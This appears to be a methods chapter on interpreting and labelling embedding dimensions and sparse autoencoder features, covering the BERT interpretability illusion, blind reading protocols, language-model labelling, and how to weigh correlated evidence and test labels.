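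Researchers who name sparse autoencoder features have compared several ways to choose the texts. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave a language model 40 short passages per feature. Names based only on the passages with the highest activations were specific but often missed much of what activated the feature. Names based on random samples covered more of it but sometimes described the top passages less well. Sampling evenly from each tenth of the activation range could produce names too broad to be useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the range.

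Some evidence also suggests that the top of the range is unusual. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes an attempt to tell strong from weak examples of a feature by comparing their embeddings. The scores were close to chance (0.5) even for tenths of the range that were far apart, except for the highest tenth, where they reached 0.64 to 0.70. The embeddings may not have captured the marked words on which the feature was active, so this is only weak evidence that the other nine tenths look alike.

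### The interpretability illusion

The best-known warning about top texts is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at Google. They embedded 624,712 sentences with BERT, an early transformer. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Each sentence's embedding was the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs for a marker at the start of the sentence.

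Coordinate 221, called a neuron in the paper, seemed to have a different meaning in each of three collections. Its top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates and reported events, such as talks about a football stadium in 2006 and a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Someone who had read only one collection could have named the coordinate with some confidence, but the three names would have had nothing in common.

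To find out how common this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. Each set contained the top sentences for a coordinate, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Two people read each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were top-scoring or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences that fitted |
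|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. A coordinate with one stable meaning would have had one.

The random directions are the most important part of this experiment, because without them a rate of 80 per cent would look like strong evidence that the coordinates are meaningful. We wouldn't expect a random mixture of 768 coordinates to stand for a concept, yet its top sentences looked as meaningful as those of the model's own coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that a convincing description doesn't distinguish a coordinate from a random direction in this setting. The review also notes that the original paper gives no confidence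 intervals. With 25 and 33 sets, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points either way, so coordinates might still have a modest advantage.

Readers agreed on a pattern in only 14 per cent of the random sets, so the top sentences really did have more in common than the random ones. Some readers found more patterns than others, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set on average, but every set had two readers.

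The result arises largely because the correlation between two texts' scores across many random directions equals the cosine between their embeddings. The two lonely texts from the earlier example have a cosine of 0.89, so they get similar scores on most random directions. Similarly, if one football report scores near the top on a random direction, other football reports will tend to as well, and the reader will think the direction represents football.

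Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by checking whether a dimension's top sentences were as similar to one another as sentences are to their nearest neighbours. The match was closer in sets with a pattern (0.026, where 1 would be a perfect match) than in sets without one (0.010), but both values are small, so the test gives the explanation only modest support.

They also found that a few odd sentences kept reappearing among the top texts for different dimensions. The 1 per cent of Quora questions that lay furthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 dimensions. The illusion persisted when they left out the most distant 10 per cent, but it's still worth counting how many dimensions share the same top texts before naming a dimension.

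### Meanings that hold in only one collection

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways an embedding space can represent a concept. A *global concept* becomes more common along a direction from any starting point in the space. A *dataset-level concept* does so only within the region that one collection occupies. A *local concept* is a cluster of similar texts, with no direction along which it becomes steadily more common. A reader can't tell these apart from one collection's top texts, because any of the three could produce ten sentences on the same theme.

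The researchers looked for the first two by dividing each collection into fifths by score on a coordinate and checking whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of coordinate-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in the same direction in all four collections for only about 1.6 per cent of pairs.

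Most of the trends therefore seem to be specific to some collections. But 1.6 per cent is still about 11,000 combinations, and agreement across four collections would almost never occur by chance, so BERT does have global directions. The quotation mark and common verbs such as "can", "is" and "was" most often had steady trends. A reader looking for topics could easily miss a dimension that tracks quoted speech or tense.

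Embedding a sentence with BERT's start marker is outdated, and developers have since trained models specifically to place similar texts together. These newer models still separate texts from different collections. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, tested ten embedding models on texts from different sources and in different languages. When they clustered summaries of US congressional bills together with senators' tweets, some clusters consisted mainly of bills and others mainly of tweets, whatever the subject. In a collection of Swiss court summaries in German and French, the first principal component separated the two languages almost perfectly.

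The researchers suggest that training contributes to this. Developers often fill each training batch with texts from a single source, so a model gets little training in placing texts from different sources close together. When they removed the directions that predicted the source, clusters matched the texts' topics better for all ten models. In one multilingual search, removing language information increased the share of documents whose counterpart ranked first, from 18 to 83 per cent.

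Removing the source in this way doesn't make it safe to read the top texts from a mixed collection. In a follow-up, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, 2026) found that more flexible classifiers could still recover much of the information about language or source even when linear ones did little better than chance. Also, when two sources have the same average score on a dimension, the one whose scores vary more can still supply most of the top ten texts.

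The short binary codes of Iacus and Qi, which come from a current embedding model, show both kinds of meaning. Iacus and Qi trained one code on 111,000 texts from nine sources and looked at the ten most common patterns of bits. For nine of them, a single source supplied at least 97 per cent of the texts. The tenth was about sports and included 500 news items, 151 newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, a tweet about an injured cricketer and a Reddit comment on playoff games. Because the theme persisted across formats, the label "sports" is much better supported than it would be if all the texts had been news.

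These studies didn't repeat the comparison with random directions, so the figures of 80 and 82 per cent apply only to BERT. There is little reason to think the problem has gone away, though, because the link between cosines and random directions holds for any embedding, and newer models are trained specifically to give similar texts high cosines.

### A reading protocol

The following procedure guards against most of these problems. The numbers suit short texts like the diary entries and can be changed.

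1. **Sample the whole range.** Draw 12 texts at random from the top 5 per cent of scores, 12 from the bottom 5 per cent and 12 from the middle tenth. Keep the handful of most extreme texts as a separate set.
2. **Limit the texts per author.** Take at most one text per person in each set. The diarists made about thirteen recordings each, so one student who was training for a marathon could otherwise turn a dimension into "running".
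3. **Match on length and topic.** For each top text, find a bottom text of similar length on the same topic, and make a second set from these pairs.
4. **Add controls.** Prepare equally large sets from random directions and from texts drawn at random. To make a random direction, standardise the coordinates and draw a weight for each from a bell curve.
5. **Hide the origin.** Have a colleague or a script give the sets code numbers and shuffle them, and hide which group within a set has the high scores.
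6. **Write the label first.** Record it, along with a sentence on what would count as a counterexample, before looking at any LIWC or questionnaire results.
7. **Count the counterexamples.** Note which texts in each group don't fit the label, including those in the middle.

Random sampling within a band keeps a few bizarre texts from determining the label. Iacus and Qi similarly read 12 random tweets with a certain bit on and 12 with it off, from a collection about the hostage siege in a Sydney café. They noticed that the first group described the incident, while the second contained prayers, solidarity and debate about religion. They then listed typical expressions and counted them in a separate part of the collection. Expressions about the incident occurred in 76 per cent of tweets with the bit on and 14 per cent of those with it off.

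Topic matching can remove what a dimension represents. If coordinate 17 tracks football, a reader who sees only football texts from both ends will not discover this. It makes sense to read the unmatched set first, then use the matched set to find out whether the dimension represents anything besides the topic. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) uses similar matching to check the names given to features. It compares the texts that activate a feature with texts of similar content, which is a harder test than using random texts.

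The reader has to label the coordinate before seeing the word-list results, because those results can easily suggest a label. A reader who knows that coordinate 656 correlates with "I", "me" and words for reasoning will see self-focus in almost any diary entry. If the reader finds self-focus without having seen the correlations, the two findings support each other to the extent that the reader was responding to more than the pronouns.

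The middle texts show whether the label fits the whole dimension or only one end. Suppose a reader labels a dimension "sadness" and reads 12 texts each from the top, middle and bottom. If sadness varies continuously along the dimension, the reader should find something like nine sad texts at the top, five in the middle and one at the bottom. Counts of nine, one and one would suggest that the dimension separates a sad group at the top from the other texts, and that something else accounts for the differences among those others.

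The control sets of random texts show how readily this reader finds patterns, and the control sets from random directions show how often similar texts collect at the end of any direction in this embedding space. If a reader finds patterns for eight of ten coordinates, eight of ten random directions and one of ten sets of random texts, the patterns are probably real, but they give no reason to think that the coordinates are natural units. A coordinate's label might still fairly describe how texts in this collection vary along it.

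With 36 texts of 57 words for each of ten coordinates, ten random directions and ten random sets, the reading comes to about 62,000 words and takes only about four hours. The matched sets would add to this. A second reader is worthwhile because the readers of the BERT sentences differed so much. A second collection of texts is also worthwhile, because reading one collection, however carefully, cannot show that a meaning is global.

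### Letting a language model choose the name

Four hours is fine for ten coordinates but not for thousands of features, so researchers often have a language model do the reading. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their setup would cost $200 per million features. Shin and Kim used this approach to label the features of their sparse autoencoder for the embedding model E5. Their procedure has four steps:

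1. They keep the features whose directions overlap little with those of other features.
2. For each one, they retrieve the sentences with the highest activation, for example the top ten. (The prompt they publish has a slot for twenty.)
3. They give these sentences and their scores to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and tell it to check first whether the sentences have a clear connection. If they don't, the model must answer "Unlabelable".
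4. Otherwise, the model returns a label of three or four words, a short description, and a category such as topic, entity or grammar.

The option to refuse is an improvement, since a language model that has to produce a name will nearly always produce one. But it only helps when the top sentences are visibly unrelated. For example, one feature responds to the name Ajax, whether it refers to the football club, the warship or the Greek hero. Shin and Kim's example sentences include all three, so the pattern is visible. If the ten highest-scoring sentences had all been about football, the label "Ajax football club" would have passed the coherence check and been wrong. The prompt makes this mistake more likely by asking for the most specific common thread.

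The top ten sentences reveal less about a feature the more often it is active. The median feature was active in about 38 sentences, so the top ten are about a quarter of its activations. A feature with the average frequency would be active in about 10,000 sentences, and the top ten would be 0.1 per cent of those.

Shin and Kim report that the model found coherent labels for the majority of the features they gave it, but they don't give the percentage. They also didn't run the coherence check on the top sentences of random directions, a comparison the BERT study calls for, so we don't know how often GPT-4o-mini would find a theme in those too. This concern is reasonable given the finding of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Shin and Kim also didn't have people code the sentences, test the labels on sentences the model hadn't seen,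 or look at a collection other than Wikipedia. A label such as "critical reception of media" may describe how Wikipedia articles summarise reviews, and the feature might pick out something else in diary entries.

The researchers did try switching features off and repeating a search. For a query about a long-jump record at the Olympic trials, switching off a feature labelled "jumping activities" brought up more sentences about records in other sports, which fits the label. However, a sentence about the long-jump record holder Mike Powell stayed in fourth place, and its similarity to the query rose slightly, from 0.8445 to 0.8495. The published examples are also selected cases, and they include no comparison with switching off an unrelated feature.

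One way to catch bad names is to ask several language models. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats three models as independent coders and takes their agreement as a sign that a name is reliable. It applies this method to 16,384 features from inside a language model and sorts the failures by cause. The models may have missed a shared spelling or grammatical form, or they may have missed a shared topic or tone. It is also possible that the texts have nothing in common. "Ajax football club" would be a failure of the first kind, which a better prompt could fix unless the feature had no pattern at all.

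Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models may agree because they share biases, so they also score each name on three measures of how well it fits. Because those measures also rely on language models, people inspect some of the features. Language models seem to detect much the same patterns as people. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, language models' scores at spotting the odd text out correlated at 0.84 with human scores. This similarity makes them useful substitutes for human readers, but it also suggests that the same illusion would mislead them.

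The choice of examples also matters. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model name about 250 features in each of two language models, then repeated the process with new random draws of examples from the same collection. On three of their four measures of how well a name fits, the ten best-named features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. The names stayed similar in wording even when their scores changed a lot, so getting nearly the same name twice doesn't show that it fits. A researcher who uses a language model should therefore follow the same protocol as for a human reader, with texts from the whole range, hidden scores and sets from random directions.

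## Combining the evidence into a label

Word-list correlations, questionnaire correlations and a reader's notes may all suggest the label "sadness". Without human coders, researchers usually justify a label by this kind of agreement. The agreement is weaker evidence if all three results could be wrong for the same reason.

### What agreement adds

Suppose each source of evidence points to sadness 80 per cent of the time when a dimension tracks sadness, and 30 per cent of the time when it tracks something else. If three sources err independently and all point to sadness, they multiply the odds that the dimension tracks it by (0.8/0.3)³, or about 19. If two of them repeat the third, the odds rise only by a factor of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7.

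Word lists, top keywords and representative texts often repeat one another because they draw on the same words. Suppose some of the student diarists spent a week revising for an exam on depression. Their recordings would be full of "depressed", "lonely" and "crying". LIWC would count these as sadness words, they would top a list of distinctive keywords, and someone skimming the highest-scoring entries would see them everywhere. All three methods would support the label "sadness" for a dimension that tracks the exam. A careful reader would notice the exam, so reading can add partly independent evidence, but only if the reader looks beyond the vocabulary. The students' own ratings of how sad they felt would probably not support the label.

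It's possible to put a number on the loss. Let k sources each estimate how strongly a dimension tracks sadness, with errors that have the same variance σ² and a correlation of r between every pair. The average of their estimates has an error variance of

σ² (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

while the average of n independent sources would have σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

a formula that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits to the statistician Leslie Kish. Three sources whose errors correlate at 0.7 carry the weight of 3/2.4, or 1.25, independent ones. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, since n can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.43 here. Just two sources do better than that if their errors correlate below 0.4. Someone who already has LIWC results will therefore usually gain more from one questionnaire than from two more lexicons. Clemen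 and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same conclusion in a more general model, and called the upper limits "remarkably low".

The 0.7 is only an illustration. Estimating r takes many cases in which the right answer is known, so it can't be calculated from a single label. Researchers have estimated it for language models that act as judges, and their results are relevant to anyone who asks several models to name a dimension. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never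 have agreed on a wrong answer.

Using different prompts or models from different companies makes judges only partly independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations provided as much evidence as 2.6 independent judges, with error correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent votes.

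Hossain and colleagues warn that such a figure describes the precision of an average and doesn't mean that one or two judges could replace the whole panel. They also show that the average correlation can hide which judges tend to make the same errors. It can hide the same thing about sources of evidence for a label. Suppose the errors of a word list and a keyword list correlate at 0.9, and a questionnaire's errors are unrelated to both. The average correlation is 0.3, so the formula gives 1.9. Dropping the keywords would raise this to 2, because the average would no longer count the same words twice, but dropping the questionnaire would lower it to 1.05. Listing what each source shares with the others is therefore more useful than reporting a single value of n.

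### Biber's factors

Naming statistical dimensions from several kinds of evidence is much older than text embeddings. In the 1980s, the linguist Douglas Biber developed *multidimensional analysis* to describe how *registers*, such as conversation, news reports and official documents, differ in their language. It has four steps:

1. The researcher counts linguistic features in every text. *Characterising Online News Comments* uses the customary set of 67 grammatical features for English.
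2. Factor analysis finds groups of features that rise and fall together.
3. Each text gets a score on each factor, and the researcher averages the scores within each register. Suppose a factor sets contractions and first-person pronouns against nouns. A transcript that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on contractions, 1.0 above on pronouns and 0.8 below on nouns would score 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 3.3.
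4. The researcher names the factor after considering its strongest features, the registers at each end, and samples of text.

A Czech version reduced 121 features to eight dimensions. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* lists their names, such as "spontaneous" versus "prepared". *A multi-dimensional analysis of native and non-native academic research articles* applies the same approach to twelve disciplines and bases each discipline's average score on 100 texts per collection.

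Biber's method has an advantage over interpreting embeddings because its scores are calculated directly from the counted features, so "many contractions and pronouns, few nouns" correctly describes the example factor. The keywords and correlations used to interpret an embedding axis are found afterwards and may account for only a small part of it. The register averages are also useful evidence, because the people who compiled the collection usually decided which texts were news reports without counting contractions.

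Even so, the same features can fit several names. Emmrich (2025), in *A scale of conceptual orality and literacy*, points out that Biber's first dimension has had three: "interactive vs. edited text" in 1986, "involved vs. informational production" in 1988, and "oral vs. literate discourse" in 2009. These names overlap, but they imply different scores for some texts. A spoken diary is oral and involved, but it isn't interactive because nobody answers the speaker. A personal letter is involved but written. The scores of such texts would help choose between the names.

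Emmrich also cites the linguist Wolfgang Raible's observation that a German theory of communicative "immediacy" and "distance" arranged genres in much the same order as Biber's first dimension. The theory started from the circumstances of communication instead of feature counts, and shared vocabulary can't easily explain the agreement. However, the agreement supports the order of the genres more than it supports any of the three names.

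### "Drift and Hesitation"

In *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening*, Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang (2026) named the axes of an embedding in a similar way and used them to predict dementia. They had 552 transcripts of people describing a drawing of a busy kitchen, with 310 from 168 people with Alzheimer's disease and 242 from 98 healthy people.

A small transformer turned each transcript into 384 numbers, and truncated SVD reduced these to 30 axes. The researchers named each axis after looking at its top keywords and its correlations with simple linguistic measures. They called axis 0 "Drift and Hesitation". Its vocabulary includes uncertain words such as "maybe", and it correlates at 0.34 with pronoun use and at 0.25 with the rate of pauses.

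The correlations of axis 0 with pronoun use and pauses are probably both real. Comparing 30 axes with 13 linguistic measures gives 390 correlations, and the largest expected by chance would be about 0.19, even if all of one person's transcripts counted as a single observation. Both correlations are larger than that. But pronoun use accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in axis 0, and pauses for about 6 per cent. If pronoun use and pauses are unrelated to each other, 82 per cent of the variation remains unexplained.

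The correlation with pauses may also be less independent than it looks. Mekulu and colleagues kept the pause markers when they cleaned the transcripts, so the embedding may partly reflect the markers used to count pauses. "Drift" has no separate support, because pronouns, pauses and the word "maybe" can't show whether a speaker wanders off the subject during the description. Comparing embeddings of the beginning and end of each description would be more relevant.

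Several other labels fit the published evidence about equally well:

- "Hedging" would explain "maybe", and speakers who are unsure what they see may also pause more.
- "Vague reference" would explain the pronouns, since a speaker who can't find the word "stool" may say "it".
- "Older or less educated speakers" is possible because the patients averaged 71.2 years of age and 12.2 years of education, compared with 64.7 and 14.0 for the healthy group.
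- "Typical description of this picture" is possible because the first SVD axis often points towards the average text unless the researcher subtracts that average, a step Mekulu and colleagues don't mention.

The classifier's performance doesn't help to choose between these labels, because renaming axis 0 "kitchen words" would leave every prediction unchanged. The classifier used eight features, three simple measures and five axes, and reached an AUC of 0.858, so it gave a randomly chosen patient's transcript a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy person's about 86 per cent of the time. This shows that the eight features together carry information about the diagnosis.

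The AUC also doesn't show how much the axes contribute, because the researchers give no result for the simple measures alone. They don't report keeping each person's transcripts together when they split the data, so the model may have been tested on people whose other transcripts it was trained on. Features that merely reflect how older people talk could also have raised the AUC, since the age difference alone would give an AUC of about 0.72 if ages followed a bell curve.

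The classifier's weights don't fit the names very well either. "Drift and Hesitation" has a weight of +0.22 and pause rate has −0.30, although the two correlate positively. "Concise Scene-Setting", which sounds like the opposite of drifting, has +0.18. Whichever group a positive weight favours, at least one of these weights has the opposite sign from what the feature's name suggests. It's hard to count the weights as support for the names, though they don't refute them either, because weights can change sign when features overlap.

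The evidence shows that, in these descriptions of one picture, transcripts with higher scores on axis 0 tended to contain more pronouns and pauses. Mekulu and colleagues go further and propose the axes as candidate biomarkers of cognitive decline. That would treat the axes as measurements, which requires evidence that axis 0 still captures hesitation when the picture, the speaker's age and the transcription change.

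### Word clusters as a hypothesis

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) also began with thin evidence but went on to check it. In *The Pinocchio Dimension*, they had 50 language models answer 45 psychological questionnaires as themselves. One principal component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation in the models' questionnaire scores. To interpret the component, they calculated how strongly the answers to each item correlated with it. They then used the Supervised Semantic Differential to fit a direction that predicts these correlations from the items' text.

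The words nearest the high end formed clusters about bodily symptoms ("dizziness", "nausea"), bodily reactions ("trembling", "gasped") and emotional distress ("despair", "loneliness"). The words at the low end were about sponsorship and hospitality, such as "restaurants" and "catering". These words suggested that the component reflects whether a model describes itself as having inner experiences.

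The direction explained only 6.9 per cent of the variation in the correlations, and the researchers calculated this figure on the same 1,324 items they had used to fit the direction. It would probably be lower for new items. Word clusters can look equally tidy whether a direction explains 7 per cent of the variation or 70, because the method always returns the nearest words, and even random directions can produce coherent themes. Those words may not appear in the questionnaires.

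The items themselves are less tidy. "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" correlates with the component at 0.82, but "I consider the people I work with to be my friends" correlates at 0.81. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from one questionnaire, including "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit", which surely describes an inner experience. The component may partly reflect something about that questionnaire, such as the direction of its answer scale.

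The researchers then had three psychology students, who didn't know the hypothesis or how the models had answered, rate 300 items on six properties. Inner-life content predicted an item's correlation with the component, with a regression weight of 0.233, but social desirability had a weight of −0.406. A readiness to agree with unflattering statements therefore describes the component at least as well as claims of inner experience do. Plisiecki and colleagues call their interpretation partial.

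*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, shows how to obtain evidence that doesn't depend on shared wording. The study tested 41 of the models with three sets of items that had no sentences in common. The single component split into two dimensions, one about distress and unflattering claims and the other about warmth, absorption and meaning. Scores on the same dimension correlated at 0.84 across the sets, compared with 0.27 for different dimensions.

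One line of evidence from the original study did not hold up when the items were reworded. For each item, the study had calculated how much more the models disagreed when answering as themselves than when imitating a person. In the new data, this measure correlated with its original values at 0.54 for identical items, 0.39 for paraphrases and 0.11 for new items on the same theme, so it evidently depended more on an item's wording than on its theme.

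### When the evidence disagrees

It's tempting to settle disagreements by majority vote, but different kinds of evidence often answer different questions. The pattern of disagreement can suggest a better label:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists and top texts suggest sadness, but the writers' own sadness scores are unrelated to the dimension | The dimension tracks talk about sadness, or the scores cover a different period | Write "talk about sadness", not "sadness" |
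| A questionnaire score correlates with the dimension, but blind readers find no theme | The dimension tracks style, length or small grammatical words | Report the correlation without a label |
| A word list correlates, but its matches mean something else in context | The lexicon has counted the wrong sense | Remove those words and recalculate |
| The top texts share a theme that hardly correlates with the dimension overall | The theme applies only to extreme scores | Restrict the label to that end |
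| The label fits one collection but not another | The meaning depends on the collection | Name the collection in the label |
| Two labels fit equally well | The evidence can't separate them | Name both, or use a broader term that covers both |

The likely direction of each source's error also matters. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* recommends comparing approaches with unrelated biases and stating the expected direction of each bias where possible. For example, if pause markers in the transcripts probably inflate a correlation with pauses, a correlation of 0.25 is weaker support for "hesitation" than it seems. Noise in a word list tends to lower correlations, so a low or missing correlation with a noisy list is only weak evidence against a label.

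The person who combines the evidence can also introduce bias. *Triangulation in biomedical research* warns that a team which runs all the analyses itself may favour the results that agree and leave out the others. A simple precaution is to ask a colleague to propose a label from the same results without seeing the first label.

### How strongly to word a label

A four-step scale keeps the wording in line with the evidence:

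| Level | Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | No pattern beyond what random texts show, or results that contradict one another | "Axis 9" |
| Described | One kind of evidence, or several kinds that rely on the same words | "Axis 0 (more pronouns and pauses)" |
| Tentative label | Two or more kinds of evidence with different likely errors agree in held-out texts, but a serious rival remains | "Axis 0, possibly hesitation" |
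| Supported label | The same, and the label also does better than its main rivals in texts that played no part in naming | "Axis 0 is associated with hesitation in picture descriptions" |

By this standard, "Drift and Hesitation" should be treated as a description. So should "self-focus" for coordinate 656 in the spoken diaries, because that label depends on word counts. The experiential reading of the questionnaire component is at most a tentative label. Even a supported label doesn't justify saying that a dimension "measures" something, because that claim requires direct validation.

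Short labels can mislead when they appear without their longer versions. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,117 articles about COVID-19 treatments, and an expert gave each end of every dimension a short label and a long one. One short label is "Statistical Rigor", but the long version describes texts that use "seemingly rigorous" statistics to create the impression that two disputed drugs reduce deaths. A reader who saw only the short label would think these texts were sound.

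Labelling both ends of a dimension is good practice because a low score often means something more specific than the absence of the property at the high end. Salari and colleagues note that the ends need not be opposites, since the word pairs typical of one end may be absent from texts at the other.

The following entry, with invented numbers, contains what a reader would need to judge a label:

| Item | Entry |
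|---|---|
| Dimension | Coordinate 88 of a named embedding model and version, standardised across texts |
| Texts | 4,000 diary entries by 400 students; entries by 200 students for naming, entries by the other 200 for checking |
| Selection | Largest lasso weight for predicting loneliness; selected in 82 of 100 resamples |
| Short label | Missing someone (tentative) |
| High end | The writer mentions an absent person and wishes they were there |
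| Low end | Errands and plans, with no absent person; not the opposite of missing someone |
| Word lists, held-out texts | Family 0.31, sadness 0.22; all categories together explain 16% of the variation |
| Known scores, held-out students | Loneliness 0.24 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.37), anxiety 0.12, average entry length 0.06 |
| Blind reading | The label fitted 9 of 12 top texts, 4 of 12 middle texts and 1 of 12 bottom texts; the reader also found themes in 7 of 10 random directions |
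| Shared evidence | Word lists and reading both rely on words such as "miss" and "mum"; the questionnaires don't |
| Rival labels | "Loneliness" remains possible; "family talk" doesn't explain the correlation with loneliness, which is still 0.22 after adjustment for family words |
| Scope | An association in student diaries; no test in other texts and no human coding |

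## Testing a label without human coders

A label like "missing someone", the invented name for coordinate 88, summarises results that the researcher already has. Testing it requires a prediction that could turn out wrong. Four kinds of test need no human coders, and it's best to write down in advance what would count as failure:

| Test | Procedure | Measure | Result that sinks the label |
|---|---|---|---|
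| Prediction | A language model that sees only the label rates held-out texts | Correlation between the ratings and the dimension | A rival label, or one borrowed from another dimension, does just as well |
| Repetition | The researcher redoes the analysis with resampled texts, new random starting values and another embedding model | Correlation between matched dimensions; how well the old label predicts the new dimension | Nothing matches, or the old label doesn't fit the match |
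| Transfer | The researcher applies the unchanged dimension and label to another collection | The prediction correlation within that collection | A correlation near zero or with the opposite sign, although the property varies there |
| Editing | The researcher changes only the named property in a text and embeds it again | Average change in score, compared with other edits of similar size | The score doesn't move, or other edits move it just as much |

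### Predicting scores from the label alone

For coordinate 88, a language model would receive the label "missing someone", a one-sentence definition and 400 held-out diary entries, and rate from 0 to 10 how well the label fits each entry. Suppose these ratings correlate with the coordinate at 0.34, ratings for the rival label "loneliness" at 0.29, and ratings for "running", a label borrowed from another coordinate, at 0.04. "Missing someone" clearly fits the coordinate better than "running". But if the ratings for "missing someone" and "loneliness" correlate with each other at 0.70, the 0.05 lead over "loneliness" is only about 1.4 standard errors. A lead of that size would need roughly 820 entries to be statistically significant, so the test doesn't rule out "loneliness".

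The texts used to test a label should cover the dimension's whole range of scores, because testing only the extremes inflates the correlation. For example, if a label's ratings and the dimension's scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.30 across all texts, the correlation rises to about 0.49 when only the top and bottom tenths are tested.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built this kind of scoring into a method called HypotheSAEs. It looks for properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline:

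1. A sparse autoencoder learns features from the embeddings of the study's own texts.
2. A lasso regression picks the features that best predict the outcome, usually 20.
3. GPT-4o reads ten texts on which a feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and names the difference. It does this three times.
4. GPT-4o-mini sees only a name and decides whether it applies to each of 100 strongly active and 100 weakly active texts. The method keeps the name with the highest F1.

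F1 combines two proportions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision measures what share of the texts that fit the name strongly activate the feature, and recall measures what share of the texts that strongly activate the feature fit the name. If a feature responds to European leaders in general, the name "Napoleon" would have high precision but low recall. A judge that answered "yes" to all 200 texts would get an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.70 is only slightly better than answering "yes" every time.

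Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each of 20 features in restaurant reviews to find out how much the choice of name matters. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best name and 0.53 for the worst, which is below what the judge could get by always answering "yes". If all ten names had been equally good, sampling error would have produced a gap of only about 0.1. For one feature, the best name, about billing and refund disputes, accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in star ratings, while the worst, about managers responding to complaints, accounted for 0.3 per cent. Someone who asks a language model for a single name could easily get a poor one.

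The F1 test leaves out texts on which the feature isn't active at all, so it doesn't measure how often the name fits them. The winning name's F1 is also slightly too high because the same texts were used to choose the name, so a fair estimate requires new texts.

The main results come from new texts. GPT-4o-mini applied 20 names in each of three collections: headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. After a Bonferroni correction, 45 of the 60 names predicted clicks, star ratings or the speaker's party, compared with between 20 and 24 for each of three other methods. This is good evidence that the names predict outcomes, but weaker evidence that they describe their features, because a name like "Criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" would predict a low rating whichever feature it came from.

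Movva and colleagues prove a result that links the two. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Then

|S(name) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the name and without the feature)

If precision is 0.80, recall is 0.75, and the name and the feature each apply to 5 per cent of texts, the limit is 0.25/0.95, or 0.26. The largest difference in click success for any name in the headline study was also 0.26. So even with this fairly good fit, a feature with a difference of 0.26 could have a name with no predictive value. The theorem explains why fit matters, but it guarantees little unless the fit is nearly perfect.

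A comparison with Wikipedia's categories shows that a label can sound right and still match the wrong texts. GPT-4o judged "hurricanes or tropical storms" to mean the same as the category for Atlantic tropical cyclones, but the F1 between the two was 0.52, compared with 0.92 for episodes of *The Simpsons*.

### High scores from random networks

A label may predict a feature's activations well without revealing anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of language models with either trained or random weights. A language model named 100 features per autoencoder, then used the names to judge which words in a passage activated each feature. For the larger networks, the scores for these judgments were similar whether the weights were trained or random. The scores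 fell to near chance only in a control where each word was input as a new random vector every time it occurred.

Much of this is because features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens. A random network still receives the same numbers each time "bank" appears, so a feature can track that word even if the network has learned nothing about banks. The label "the word 'bank'" would then be correct and score well. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, but the average scores didn't reflect this difference.

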